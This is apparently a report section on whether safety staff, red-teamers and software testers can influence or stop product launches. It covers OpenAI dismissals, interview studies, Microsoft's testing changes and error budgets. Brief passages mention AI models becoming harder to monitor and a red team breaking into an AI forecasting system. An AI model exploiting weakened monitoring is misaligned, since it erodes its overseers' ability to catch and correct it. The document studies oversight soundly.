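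The three also answered accusations they had heard were circulating among staff. The Information had published an article on 1 September about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. The three denied being the article's source and said it had damaged their efforts to persuade several companies to limit the development of such models. They had also heard rumours about a memo to the board, but wrote that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

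OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also claimed that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader agreed "strongly" with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

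Both sides could be partly right. A company that opens its records to outsiders needs rules on what staff may hand over, and Korbak might have broken one while doing the job OpenAI had given him. The three admitted that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Wang accepted that she had opened a sensitive email. But OpenAI hasn't published the violations it alleges, so outsiders can't compare them with the rules. METR could presumably confirm some of what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment on the dismissals.

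None of the three has claimed to have lost their job for trying to block a release, but Korbak had investigated why Astra and similar models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. OpenAI released Astra despite this weakness, which it disclosed at the time. In their letter, the three urged AI companies not to go ahead with developments that would make models even harder to monitor. A company that followed this advice would have to hold back some models that were otherwise ready to sell.

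The dismissals also came within days of the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, though no public account connects the three researchers with that decision. In about a week, OpenAI acted on some researchers' warnings at considerable expense and dismissed three others who worked on related problems. Describing the company as either hostile to safety research or devoted to it would ignore one of these events.

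### The fear of a chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues were most concerned about the people who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone dismissed in October, everyone was "left guessing where the line is". Wang warned staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders that "you could be next".

Suppose a tester doubts a result shortly before a launch and wants a second opinion from an evaluator at METR. With clear rules on outside contact, the tester can ask a permitted question within the hour. But if the rules are vague and three colleagues have just lost their jobs, the tester may decide not to ask, even though nobody has ordered them to keep quiet. The test report would then look complete to the Safety Advisory Group.

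The main evidence that this is happening is the letter itself, written by people who had just lost their jobs. Nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar complaint in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, when he described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AI.

In an earlier, similar case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. By his account, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8* (2024), the company accused him of leaking because he sent a document to outside researchers for comment. Two similar disputes in under three years suggest that OpenAI's staff and managers have had different ideas about what staff may share, whichever side was right in each case.

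Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI still works with METR, which was among the embedded assessors it announced in November. But the assessors have limited freedom to talk to employees, so a nervous tester still has no easy way to reach them.

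### What an objection can cost

Most American employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. AI companies also pay staff partly in equity that they earn over time, which makes dismissal much more expensive for the employee. If a tester has $2 million in equity still to earn and thinks an objection carries a 5% risk of dismissal, the expected loss is

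0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000.

The figures are invented to illustrate a real incentive. The tester alone bears this loss, while most of the benefit of stopping a harmful launch goes to strangers. Equity also gives the tester a stake in the success of the product they are testing.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement terms, a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the press reported it. Silence from people who left before then is therefore very weak evidence that they had nothing to criticise.

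That June, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that banned staff from criticising them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them enough, because those laws mainly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

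California's SB 53 has filled part of that gap, but it would help little in the disputes described here. Harm from erotic chatbots would rarely count as a catastrophe, and the law doesn't protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. A dismissed employee may also have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, which is difficult if the company gives a different reason or no written reason.

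Rosenbacke and colleagues would protect objectors more directly. They want each challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through, which is hard to arrange when staff hold equity. They compare the protection they want to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop production without being punished. A mistaken stop to a model launch could last weeks, however, rather than the few minutes lost on a production line. An AI company would probably accept such a rule more readily if the stop expired after a day or two unless someone more senior renewed it.

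### Why some leave and others stay

Staff also leave for reasons that have little to do with losing an argument. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy, left in October 2024. He complained about limits on what he could publish, but he also expected to be more persuasive outside the industry, because people often dismiss a company's warnings as hype. Altman had commented on a draft of his farewell post.

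Competitors recruit safety staff too. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, reported in January that Anthropic was still hiring alignment researchers away from OpenAI, including Andrea Vallone, one of OpenAI's senior safety research leads. A researcher might move because the new employer listens more, pays more or has more interesting work, and may not know which reason mattered most.

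Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In his resignation letter, quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he complained that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he didn't identify a release or a decision. He also listed his achievements, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that Anthropic had put into use, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*.

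Others criticise their employer and keep their jobs. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress testing at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger believed Anthropic was making an honest effort but still had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

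Hubinger agreed with much of what Coxon had said but chose to stay, which let him keep taking part in internal reviews like the critique his team wrote for Claude Opus 4. Coxon reached a very large audience outside the company after giving up whatever influence he had inside it. Hubinger's remarks suggest that Anthropic tolerates blunt public criticism from at least one senior researcher, though a junior tester might not feel as safe speaking out.

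Staff can protect themselves by objecting together. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Dismissing hundreds of researchers would badly damage a company, so each signer took a smaller risk than someone objecting alone. In September Amodei wrote that the industry had to slow down, and Altman agreed. The letter may have influenced them, but the summer's break-ins and the attention Coxon received may have too.

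The researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra got the result they presumably wanted and had no reason to resign over it. People who win such arguments rarely publish letters about them, so public statements by departing staff over-represent objections that failed, much as leaks to reporters do.

Turnover figures could help correct for this, but no AI company seems to publish them for its safety staff. The best-known number comes from Kokotajlo, a former employee who estimated in August 2024 that about half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. He counted only the people he knew about, and he told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons for resigning. A more useful study would follow everyone in a safety team over several years and record who had objected to a launch, what the company decided and who then left.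 It would also need the same figures for engineers outside the team, because staff of every kind move between AI companies.

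## Interviews and surveys of responsible AI staff

Researchers have used anonymous interviews and surveys to reach staff who may disagree with a launch but neither resign nor contact a reporter. Most of these studies concern responsible AI staff, who check AI products for problems such as unfair treatment of some users, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can explain. These staff may work in a dedicated team, in trust and safety or in an ordinary engineering job. The researchers mostly collected people's accounts of their work and did not follow a set of launches from start to finish, so the studies are better evidence of how staff lose influence than of how often they do.

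### Three early studies

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and some volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. Interviewees most often said that their organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially bad publicity. In several cases, an organisation created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model close to deployment.

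The researchers then held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto AI systems, and wanted no other consideration to be able to override that veto. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks do not give ordinary employees this right.

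*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI. Colleagues were usually friendly to these staff and agreed with their aims, but the staff generally had no authority to require changes before a launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team when it stood in the way of a launch. A director at a large technology company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

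*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey of 115 people who worked on all kinds of software and interviews with 21 of them, all conducted in 2022. It found that engineers could often get a bug fixed but had much less success opposing a feature or product that the company wanted. When one engineer reported a possible safety fault in software for construction cranes, the company investigated thoroughly, because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. He also objected to a feature that rounded map coordinates and could wrongly deny people flood insurance. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to dismiss him, and he quit.

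### Late reviews and launch dates

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed said that product teams consulted them late, for example after training a model but before deploying it. A reviewer consulted at the design stage can suggest different data or argue against using AI for the feature, but giving the same advice shortly before launch means asking a manager to miss a deadline. Interviewees said that leaders set these deadlines partly to beat investors' expectations, and that product managers decided whether there was time for a review.

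Companies also judged teams by a few metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. One intern's job was to look for proof that a company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it. He didn't see anyone find evidence that strong during his internship, and without it the company kept favouring features that increased engagement.

Engineers also wanted a numerical pass mark for fairness. When one interviewee recommended tools for measuring it, they asked him whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%. Such questions often had no clear answer. Google's Jen Gennai reportedly mentioned the same two figures. Without an agreed pass mark, a reviewer first has to persuade the product team to accept one.

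Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found similar problems among red-teamers in China. They interviewed 17 people who did this work or were close to it. Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. On the fifth day of one test, a red-teamer's boss hinted that the testers should let the colleagues defending the system (the "blue team") win, to avoid a lot of trouble later.

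Another red team broke into an AI weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not fix it. Managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop. When testing comes this late, managers may resist a serious finding more than a minor one, because fixing a serious flaw can require rebuilding the product.

### Personal ties and reorganisations

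Staff without authority relied on people they knew, so whether a team fixed a problem could depend on whether the reviewer got on with the right engineer. A trust and safety worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave found out who had the most influence in a product team before presenting results to it. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, needed engineers' help but had to be careful not to message them too often.

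Good relations with a manager could also make it harder to object. Some of the people Widder and colleagues surveyed were reluctant to raise a concern because their boss was friendly. One interviewee found it easier to challenge his manager when working remotely, because he cared less about the manager's opinion of him.

Reorganisations break these ties. The intern who had to look for proof of financial harm had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier staff had already tried. Several companies also closed or sharply reduced their AI ethics and trust and safety teams during the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026).

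Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams in this period. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) quotes the company's defence that staff had moved "within the individual product teams" that build its services. Staff inside a product team hear about features earlier, which could help with late reviews. But an interviewee of Ren and colleagues thought that red-teamers who worked closely with developers became less creative, because they knew how the developers had trained the model and looked for faults mainly where this suggested.

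### Arguments that managers accept

Many staff avoided talking about ethics. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. An interviewee in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. A researcher who worried about software that identifies people by their faces told his managers that they didn't have enough staff to build it, and got his project changed to the easier task of checking whether two photographs match.

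*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 professionals in the United States. Ethics staff had little authority over products, but they could get changes made by presenting a concern as a response to regulation or as quality assurance. Product teams apparently took defects more seriously than moral objections, which suggests that staff who cannot block a launch can still have some influence by arguing about quality.

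The approach works less well for harms that are neither illegal nor obvious defects. For example, some lonely users might come to depend on a chatbot that works as designed and breaks no law. A reviewer would have trouble calling this a defect, especially if those users rate the chatbot highly. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because staff can act only on the concerns that fit the company's existing priorities.

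Regulation can also encourage a company to do just enough. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company would not be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". The company expected regulators to single out the worst offender, and thought that being the safest would make its service less pleasant for customers. Another red team checked whether a chatbot would produce any of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms on a list compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. A rule like this gives testers a clear failure to report, but only for the harms on the list.

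### What had changed by 2026

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the largest overview, reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 mention that companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In many of them, staff met resistance from leaders when the work would be expensive or delay a launch. Start-ups had even more trouble than large companies finding time for responsible AI work.

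The review also found progress. In studies from before 2023, individual enthusiasts often started the work and improvised their methods. Later studies describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests and oversight committees, and at some companies documenting a model's behaviour now counts towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

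The figure of 120 studies measures how often researchers heard the complaint, not how common the problem is among companies. Several studies may have drawn on the same large employers, and researchers who ask about obstacles will usually hear about some. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, which is a reason for some caution about the progress they found, though their findings on priorities are unfavorable to the industry.

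A specialist job also doesn't give someone power over a launch. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a stronger approval process at their companies, which required an impact assessment at the start of a project and had a committee review and approve any "sensitive use". Most of the others had no formal process or envied the one their companies had for privacy and security.

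*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports on about 22 hours of observing work at one technology organisation. The researchers had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found that getting technical staff to use them was the bigger problem. The evidence comes from a single organisation, but it is useful because it does not depend on responsible AI staff's own accounts of being ignored.

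### Red-teamers, trust and safety staff and evaluators

Red-teamers often had low status as well as little time. Ren and colleagues describe a government project on which six junior red-teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on red-teamers' mental health, points to insecure contracts, limited healthcare benefits and a lack of open discussion, possibly because of non-disclosure agreements. Insecure contracts also give red-teamers a reason not to press unwelcome findings.

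The best recent evidence on trust and safety staff comes from social media companies. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 content moderation professionals from industry and civil society, ranging from part-time moderators to corporate vice-presidents. Blackwell concluded that companies put growth and new technology ahead of user safety and had underinvested in safety for years. Moderators mostly deal with what users post after a product is running, so the study provides little evidence on whether they could stop the release of a new AI model.

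People who evaluate products built on language models seem to take part earlier. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study, found that experts contributed throughout development. Even an evaluator who scored replies systematically admitted that the result was ultimately "based on vibes". Others used informal trials to decide what to test formally later. These trials resemble OpenAI's "vibe checks" of ChatGPT updates.

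The table compares the groups as far as the studies allow. "Not reported" means that the published findings give no clear answer.

| Staff | When teams consult them | Whether a launch needs their approval | Pay and promotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible AI staff | Often late, though earlier in some recent studies | At a few companies, for sensitive uses | Some volunteers; companies often reward product goals instead |
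| Red-teamers in China | Usually after developers have built the software | Not reported | Often students, interns or junior staff |
| Trust and safety staff | Not reported | Not reported | From part-time moderators to vice-presidents |
| Evaluators of language-model products | Throughout development | Not reported | Not reported |
| Software engineers | While they build the product | No, but they can refuse to do the work | Often well paid, though some depend on the job for a visa |

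In some industries, companies must involve a safety specialist. NHS England, which runs England's health service, requires both the makers of health software and the organisations that use it to appoint a clinical safety officer, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems*. The officer must be a senior, registered clinician and is accountable for the system's safety documentation. The officer doesn't necessarily have a veto, but a product team can't decide that it doesn't need the officer, as the director decided about his company's fairness team.

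Unlike reviewers, engineers can refuse to do work that the company needs. An engineer on hospital software told Widder and colleagues that he had refused to carry out a rushed update because it could endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him, and the company reconsidered whether it needed the update. But refusal often fails. When another respondent objected to a project, the company hired someone else to do it.

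Most engineers might not refuse. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. Almost three-quarters said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, such as a security tool that watches citizens. More than half had regretted the social effects of a project at their current company. The feature was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the engineers who resisted in Widder and colleagues' study were not typical.

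### Who took part in the studies

People with a grievance may be more willing to give an interview. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, and they warn that their results can't show how common any concern is. Rakova and colleagues found some participants through other participants, who may have recommended people with similar views. Even if 26 people were chosen at random and 11 of them were volunteers, the true share of volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 61%.

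Secrecy could bias the results in the other direction. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Some of those who declined may have had the most serious disputes to describe, so it isn't clear whether the sample was more or less discontented than the staff as a whole.

The studies are also a poor match for today's leading AI developers. Rakova and colleagues held their interviews three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The companies in the study by Ali and colleagues had at least about 6,000 employees, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had in 2022. Both studies took place before companies published the safety frameworks that now govern the release of their most capable models. Research safety staff at those companies can cite a capability threshold or a required report,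 which most people in the early studies could not.

More recent research hasn't closed this gap. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on interviews with 22 people, including several students, but the questions were mainly about how they built and used data for attacking models. Only nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

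Few researchers have questioned the executives who make the decisions. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) questioned 12 powerful people in government, business, academia and civil society, but about institutional change rather than particular model releases. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. A manager might describe a dispute differently from the reviewer, for example by saying that the reviewer's evidence was weak or that the team had already fixed the problem.

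Despite these weaknesses, the studies agree on much. Fairness specialists in the United States and red-teamers in China both described late testing and pressure not to delay a product. They worked under different laws and in different years, so one badly run company or one unusual group of interviewees is less likely to explain the pattern.

### Comparison with the leaked documents

The emails from Meta support several of the interviewees' claims. Child safety staff there also had to persuade product managers, and Nick Clegg's argument against sexual chatbots was partly about reputation. Numbers may have mattered too, since Meta cited test results as its reason for not launching another chatbot.

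But some of Meta's safety staff led whole departments, and staff objected while the company was still developing romantic chatbots for teenagers. Mark Zuckerberg still reportedly rejected the parental controls they wanted. Clegg warned of a backlash, the kind of argument that many interviewees thought worked best, but this didn't keep teenagers off the chatbots either. Early review and senior reviewers may therefore achieve little when the chief executive wants the product.

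Interviews can also capture moments in a dispute that a court would probably never see. A boss who hints that the blue team should win is unlikely to put it in an email, but an interviewee can describe the hint. Because interviewees are promised anonymity, however, outsiders cannot check the account against the company's records.

Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed hoped that companies would one day require a responsible AI review before releasing a new feature. In a similar review at Meta, legal, public policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist all approved chatbot rules that allowed "sensual" conversations with children.

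## Research on software testers' influence over launches

Software companies were debating testers' power long before the first chatbot release. Some people in the industry think testers should be gatekeepers who must approve a product before it ships. Others think testers should report problems and let a manager decide. Researchers have studied testers in several countries, but few asked directly whether those testers could stop a release.

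### The case for gatekeepers

For decades, many companies made testing a separate phase near the end of a project, done by a separate team. *Organizational Patterns between Developers and Testers* (Doležel and Felderer, 2018) reviews research and trade literature on how this shaped testers' view of their job. Trainers and handbooks encouraged testers to act as advocates, gatekeepers or even police for quality, and one 2011 handbook told quality departments to "bite if necessary".

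The main argument for gatekeepers is that testers need independence. People who write a program tend to check the things they expected to go wrong and miss the rest. According to a standard syllabus for certifying testers, some independence from the author often makes a tester better at finding faults. Supporters of gatekeeping apply the same reasoning to the release decision. Unlike a tester outside the project, a manager who has promised customers a date has a motive to call a fault minor. If the release needs the tester's approval, the manager has to answer the tester's objection before shipping.

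This argument is reasonable but has little research behind it. Doležel and Felderer found that advice on how testers should behave often came from the personal experience of trainers and mentors, and that companies choosing between these roles had few studies to guide them.

### The case for reporters

Michael Bolton, a consultant who trains testers, argues the opposite in DevelopSense's *Pressing the Green Button*. For years, he had heard from testers whose employers made them sign off on products. One used software with a green "approve" button and a red "reject" button, and delivery to the client usually required pressing the green one. By pressing it, the tester was supposed to vouch that the product had no errors and would satisfy a client the tester had never met and could not contact.

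The company had given the tester the power to block releases, and the tester rejected products for even one minor fault. This annoyed developers who had been friendly until then, and project managers whose work ran late and over budget. The tester expected to be pressured to "just approve" and then blamed if a fault came to light later, so the tester told the project managers that they could override a rejection at any time.

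Bolton advises testers to decline authority over launches unless it comes with a manager's title and salary. He argues that nobody can know a product is free of errors, so nobody should have to certify that it is. Delaying a launch also uses money and staff time that a tester doesn't control. He says testers should look for problems that might matter to someone important, explain why, and let managers decide whether any is a "showstopper".

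If the company insists on "approve" and "reject" buttons, Bolton would have testers redefine them. "Approve" would mean only that the tester knows of no problem in that area that threatens the product's value. "Reject" would mean that the tester knows of such a problem, or suspects one with reason and hasn't had the chance to look for it. Under that definition, OpenAI's safety staff could have rejected GPT-4o in May 2024 because they had only a week to test it, even if they had found nothing dangerous. Managers could still have launched it, but they would have been told plainly that the testing was incomplete.

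Bolton's approach spares testers the blame for decisions they don't control. It may also make them more candid, because a tester who reports a small fault no longer holds up everyone else's work. But it offers no remedy when managers ignore a good warning, as OpenAI's managers did with their expert testers in April 2025.

Being able to press the button also doesn't mean that a tester makes the decision. A former head of testing commented under the article that he used to press such buttons, but only after business staff had sent him their decisions. Bolton replied that the question was who had the authority to decide that someone should press the button.

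### How often testers take part in release decisions

Surveys from the early 2010s suggest that most companies consulted testers about releases but didn't let them decide alone. For *Software Development Practices in New Zealand*, Kirk and Tempero (2012) surveyed 195 people from 51 software organisations. About half (51%) reported that the QA team always took part in release decisions, and 73% reported that it never made them alone. In the University of Auckland's *SPPI Practices Participant Survey*, a questionnaire from the same research project, "always" meant more than 90% of the time and "never" meant less than 10%.

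*A Survey of Software Engineering Practices in Turkey (extended version)* (2014) describes a similar pattern among 202 software engineers, who rated how often their organisations followed ten product release practices. The most common was including QA or test staff in the release decision, and the least common was letting QA decide alone.

The Turkish questionnaire had no question about whether QA staff could block a release that everyone else wanted, so a tester who attended the meeting may have had a veto, one vote among several, or only a chance to speak. The sample also leaned towards developers, about 68% of the respondents worked in Ankara, and military software was the most common product. But the two surveys covered very different countries, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that QA teams rarely had sole control of releases at the time.

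Deadlines limit testers' influence before any meeting takes place. The Turkish paper cites a 2013 survey by the country's testing board in which half the respondents gave time as a reason for ending their tests, and 11% gave budget. Rooksby notes in *Testing in the Wild* that testing can easily take more than half the human effort on a project, which makes it an obvious place to save time when a project is late.

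*Untested code deployed by 60% as AI speeds development* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,501 people at organisations with more than 150 employees. The survey found that 60% of organisations were putting untested code into production, a share that had changed little. Tricentis, which published the survey, sells testing software and so benefits from an alarming result. Even if the true figure is much lower, testers have little influence over launches at a company where developers can ship without their approval.

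The market also affects what testers can object to. In an article for AgileConnection, a tester described moving to inkjet printers after eight years in medical products. The printer company had shorter specifications and much less formal release criteria, and meeting the release date was "all-important". The tester's first reaction was that colleagues "just don't care about quality!" *‘Good’ Organisational Reasons for ‘Bad’ Software Testing*, an ethnographic study of a small software company, similarly concludes that the organisation, not a technical standard, determined what counted as "rigorous" testing there. A fault that would block the release of a medical device may therefore be too small to mention at a printer company, even if the same person finds it.

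### Responsibility without much power

One detailed study found that even testers of safety-critical software worked to a date they could not change. For *Understanding Software Testers in the Automotive Industry*, Pérez Rentería y Hernández and Marsden (2014) spent five months with a team in Germany that tested crash-protection software for a large car-parts supplier. They interviewed six testers and four managers, then surveyed 11 of the team's 12 testers.

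The supplier and the carmaker had agreed on a virtually fixed date for the start of production. Testing came last, so every earlier delay cut into the testers' time. Nine of the 11 testers complained that software, hardware or requirements reached them late, eight that project plans were unrealistic, and six that they had too little time to test. Ten felt responsible for their work, but only seven thought they had the power to decide their own daily tasks. One described the job in a way Bolton might have agreed with: "The role is clear: to find and log defects."

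Ten of the 11 testers found the work interesting, and one remembered senior managers telling staff that each person's work had helped save thirty lives on average. Testers can evidently be enthusiastic about the job without being able to stop a delivery. However, the study covers one small team whose managers had asked for the research, and the researchers didn't examine a case in which a tester wanted to postpone production.

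They also cite earlier research in India, which they summarize as finding that testers with both responsibility and power were more enthusiastic than those with responsibility alone. They attribute this to Shah and Harrold (2013), in *Culture and Testing*, but that paper's abstract describes a different question. Shah and Harrold spent four months at an Indian company that tested software for foreign clients, and compared a team working for a Japanese client with one working for an American client. The teams differed in structure, expectations and levels of trust, among other things. The finding about power may come from other work by the same researchers, so it is weak support for giving testers a veto.

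In *An ethnographically-informed analysis of the influence of culture on global software-testing practice* (2014), Shah combined three studies of Indian companies that tested software for clients abroad and identified four cultural patterns that shaped the work, including agreement and trust. An outside tester depends on the client for the contract and for information, and the client decides what to release. Contractors who red-team AI models are in much the same position.

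### Where testers sit in a company

Doležel and Felderer describe three ways to organise testing. In the traditional arrangement, testers have their own department. In the second, which spread with agile development (building software in short cycles with mixed teams), testers join the programmers' team. In the third, the company abolishes the tester's job and expects every engineer to test.

A separate testing department can object without fear of upsetting the project's manager, but it may lose touch with the project and hear about problems late. Testers who answer to the same manager as the programmers hear about problems sooner, but that manager also has to deliver on time. Doležel and Felderer found no simple remedy for this conflict, and Anthropic's Model Quality team probably faces a similar one.

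Putting testers on the programmers' team doesn't always improve relations either. Doležel and Felderer cite a study in which more testers in agile teams than in traditional ones were unhappy with their relationship with developers. The third arrangement avoids this conflict because it has no separate testers, but it also leaves nobody whose main job is to find reasons not to ship.

### What happened at Microsoft

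Microsoft is the best-known company to have moved to the third arrangement. *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, by Gergely Orosz, describes the change from inside Skype, which Microsoft owned. Until around 2014, Microsoft commonly employed one "software development engineer in test" for every two developers. These test engineers mostly wrote test programs instead of product code. Orosz's team at Skype for Xbox One had 12 developers, six test engineers and a test lead.

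When a developer on that team finished a feature, they passed it to a tester, who usually found a fault and sent it back. The developer fixed it a few days later, and the tester found another. Developers and testers came to feel like separate teams with different goals, and some developers looked down on testing.

In early 2014 Orosz joined Skype for Web, where the team wanted to release more often but testers took a day or two to look at each change. The team's leaders quietly had the three testers write product code and made the six developers responsible for testing their own code. Arguments about whether to fix a bug that a tester had found stopped, because the engineers who found bugs also fixed them. Orosz considers this a clear gain, and for ordinary bugs it probably was. But some of those arguments must have been about faults that a developer wrongly thought were harmless, and after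 the change an engineer could decide alone whether to fix them.

Microsoft formally retired the role in mid-2014. In July it announced that it would cut 18,000 of its roughly 127,000 jobs, including 12,500 in its Nokia phone business. Fortune's *Microsoft seen planning biggest round of job cuts in five years* (2014) had reported just beforehand that software testers might be affected, and many lost their jobs. According to an article reposted by Scrum Inc., chief executive Satya Nadella had told Bloomberg that for cloud software it made more sense for developers to test and fix bugs than to have a separate team do it. Microsoft kept some specialist testers. An unnamed source told Business Insider that they would now check whole products or services instead of individual features.

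### Whether quality suffered

Neither side has good evidence about how this affected quality. Orosz thinks the change went fine, and quotes Brian Harry, a senior Microsoft engineer who described one large team's experience in 2017. The team's tens of thousands of tests took most of a day to run, and checking the results for false failures took many more hours. The team merged its developers and testers and replaced the old tests with faster ones. Harry reported that quality, speed and job satisfaction improved, but his account doesn't give fault counts from before and after the change.

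Business Insider's *One of Satya Nadella's key changes at Microsoft could be backfiring* blamed the new system for bugs in the first big update to Windows 10. Three years later, The Register's opinion piece *Memo to Microsoft* (2018) made a similar argument and called the situation a "QA crisis". Neither article compares fault rates, and Microsoft was also changing how often it updated Windows and relying more on volunteers to try early versions. Complaints have continued, and Ars Technica's *Microsoft's "commitment to Windows quality" starts with overhaul of beta program* (2026) reports that Microsoft has promised to address them and is reorganising its public testing programme. Nobody can say how many of today's faults the testers dismissed in 2014 would have caught.

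Both sides may be right about their own products. Engineers can correct an online service for everyone within minutes, so a missed fault does limited damage. Windows runs on a great many kinds of computers, and a bad update may leave a machine unable to download the fix. Orosz accepts that Windows needs a different approach to quality from an online service.

Smaller studies also reach different conclusions. Khalane (2013) studied a team using Scrum, an agile method, and found that working without a dedicated tester overloaded staff, caused quality problems and left the team short of expertise. Doležel and Felderer accept that teams can work very well without dedicated testers but warn established companies against adopting this approach without studying the risks.

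*Comparison of release engineering practices in a large mature company* (Laukkanen, Paasivaara and colleagues, 2018) compares two organizations that built competing products for the same market. One was a 180-person unit of a company with more than 20,000 employees. The other was a 50-person startup, which the larger company later bought because the startup's product was selling better. The researchers interviewed nine people at each.

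The startup did less checking of its own and relied more on its customers, which brought quick feedback but also more faults in the released product. That supports the case for testers, but surprisingly, the large company's extra checking didn't prevent faults from reaching customers either. The researchers studied only two organisations, so they couldn't separate the effect of testing from other differences, such as the number of customers and sites. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that another approval step makes a product safer. If the reviewers can't find the important faults, their approval mainly adds delay. Economists have tried to calculate when further testing stops being worth that delay.

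### Error budgets

Gatekeepers and reporters both have to argue about each release. Some organisations avoid this by agreeing on the conditions for a stop in advance.

Engineers who run large online services, first at Google and then elsewhere, use an error budget. The company sets a target for how much of the time a service should work, and the remainder is the budget. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows

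0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes

of downtime. While some of the budget is left, developers can release as often as they like. Suppose a faulty release takes the service down for 30 minutes and another takes it down for 15. The total is 45 minutes, so ordinary releases stop, and developers work on reliability until enough of the earlier downtime has dropped out of the 30-day period.

The person who enforces the freeze only needs to show that the service has already failed too often, not that the next release is dangerous. Developers also have a reason to test carefully, because a bad release uses up time they will want later. The product's managers help set the target, so they can't easily dismiss the freeze as a tester's personal opinion.

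An error budget is weaker than a veto. Google's published example policy exempts urgent fixes and security patches, and lets the chief technology officer settle disputes about what it requires. An executive can also lower the reliability target, but that means openly accepting more downtime, which is harder than telling a tester that a particular bug doesn't matter.

### The quality unit in drug manufacturing

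American drug law gives quality control staff much more power than software testers have. Under federal rules (21 CFR 211.22), every drug manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. Before a batch goes on sale, the unit must review and approve its production records. If it finds an unexplained discrepancy, the company has to investigate.

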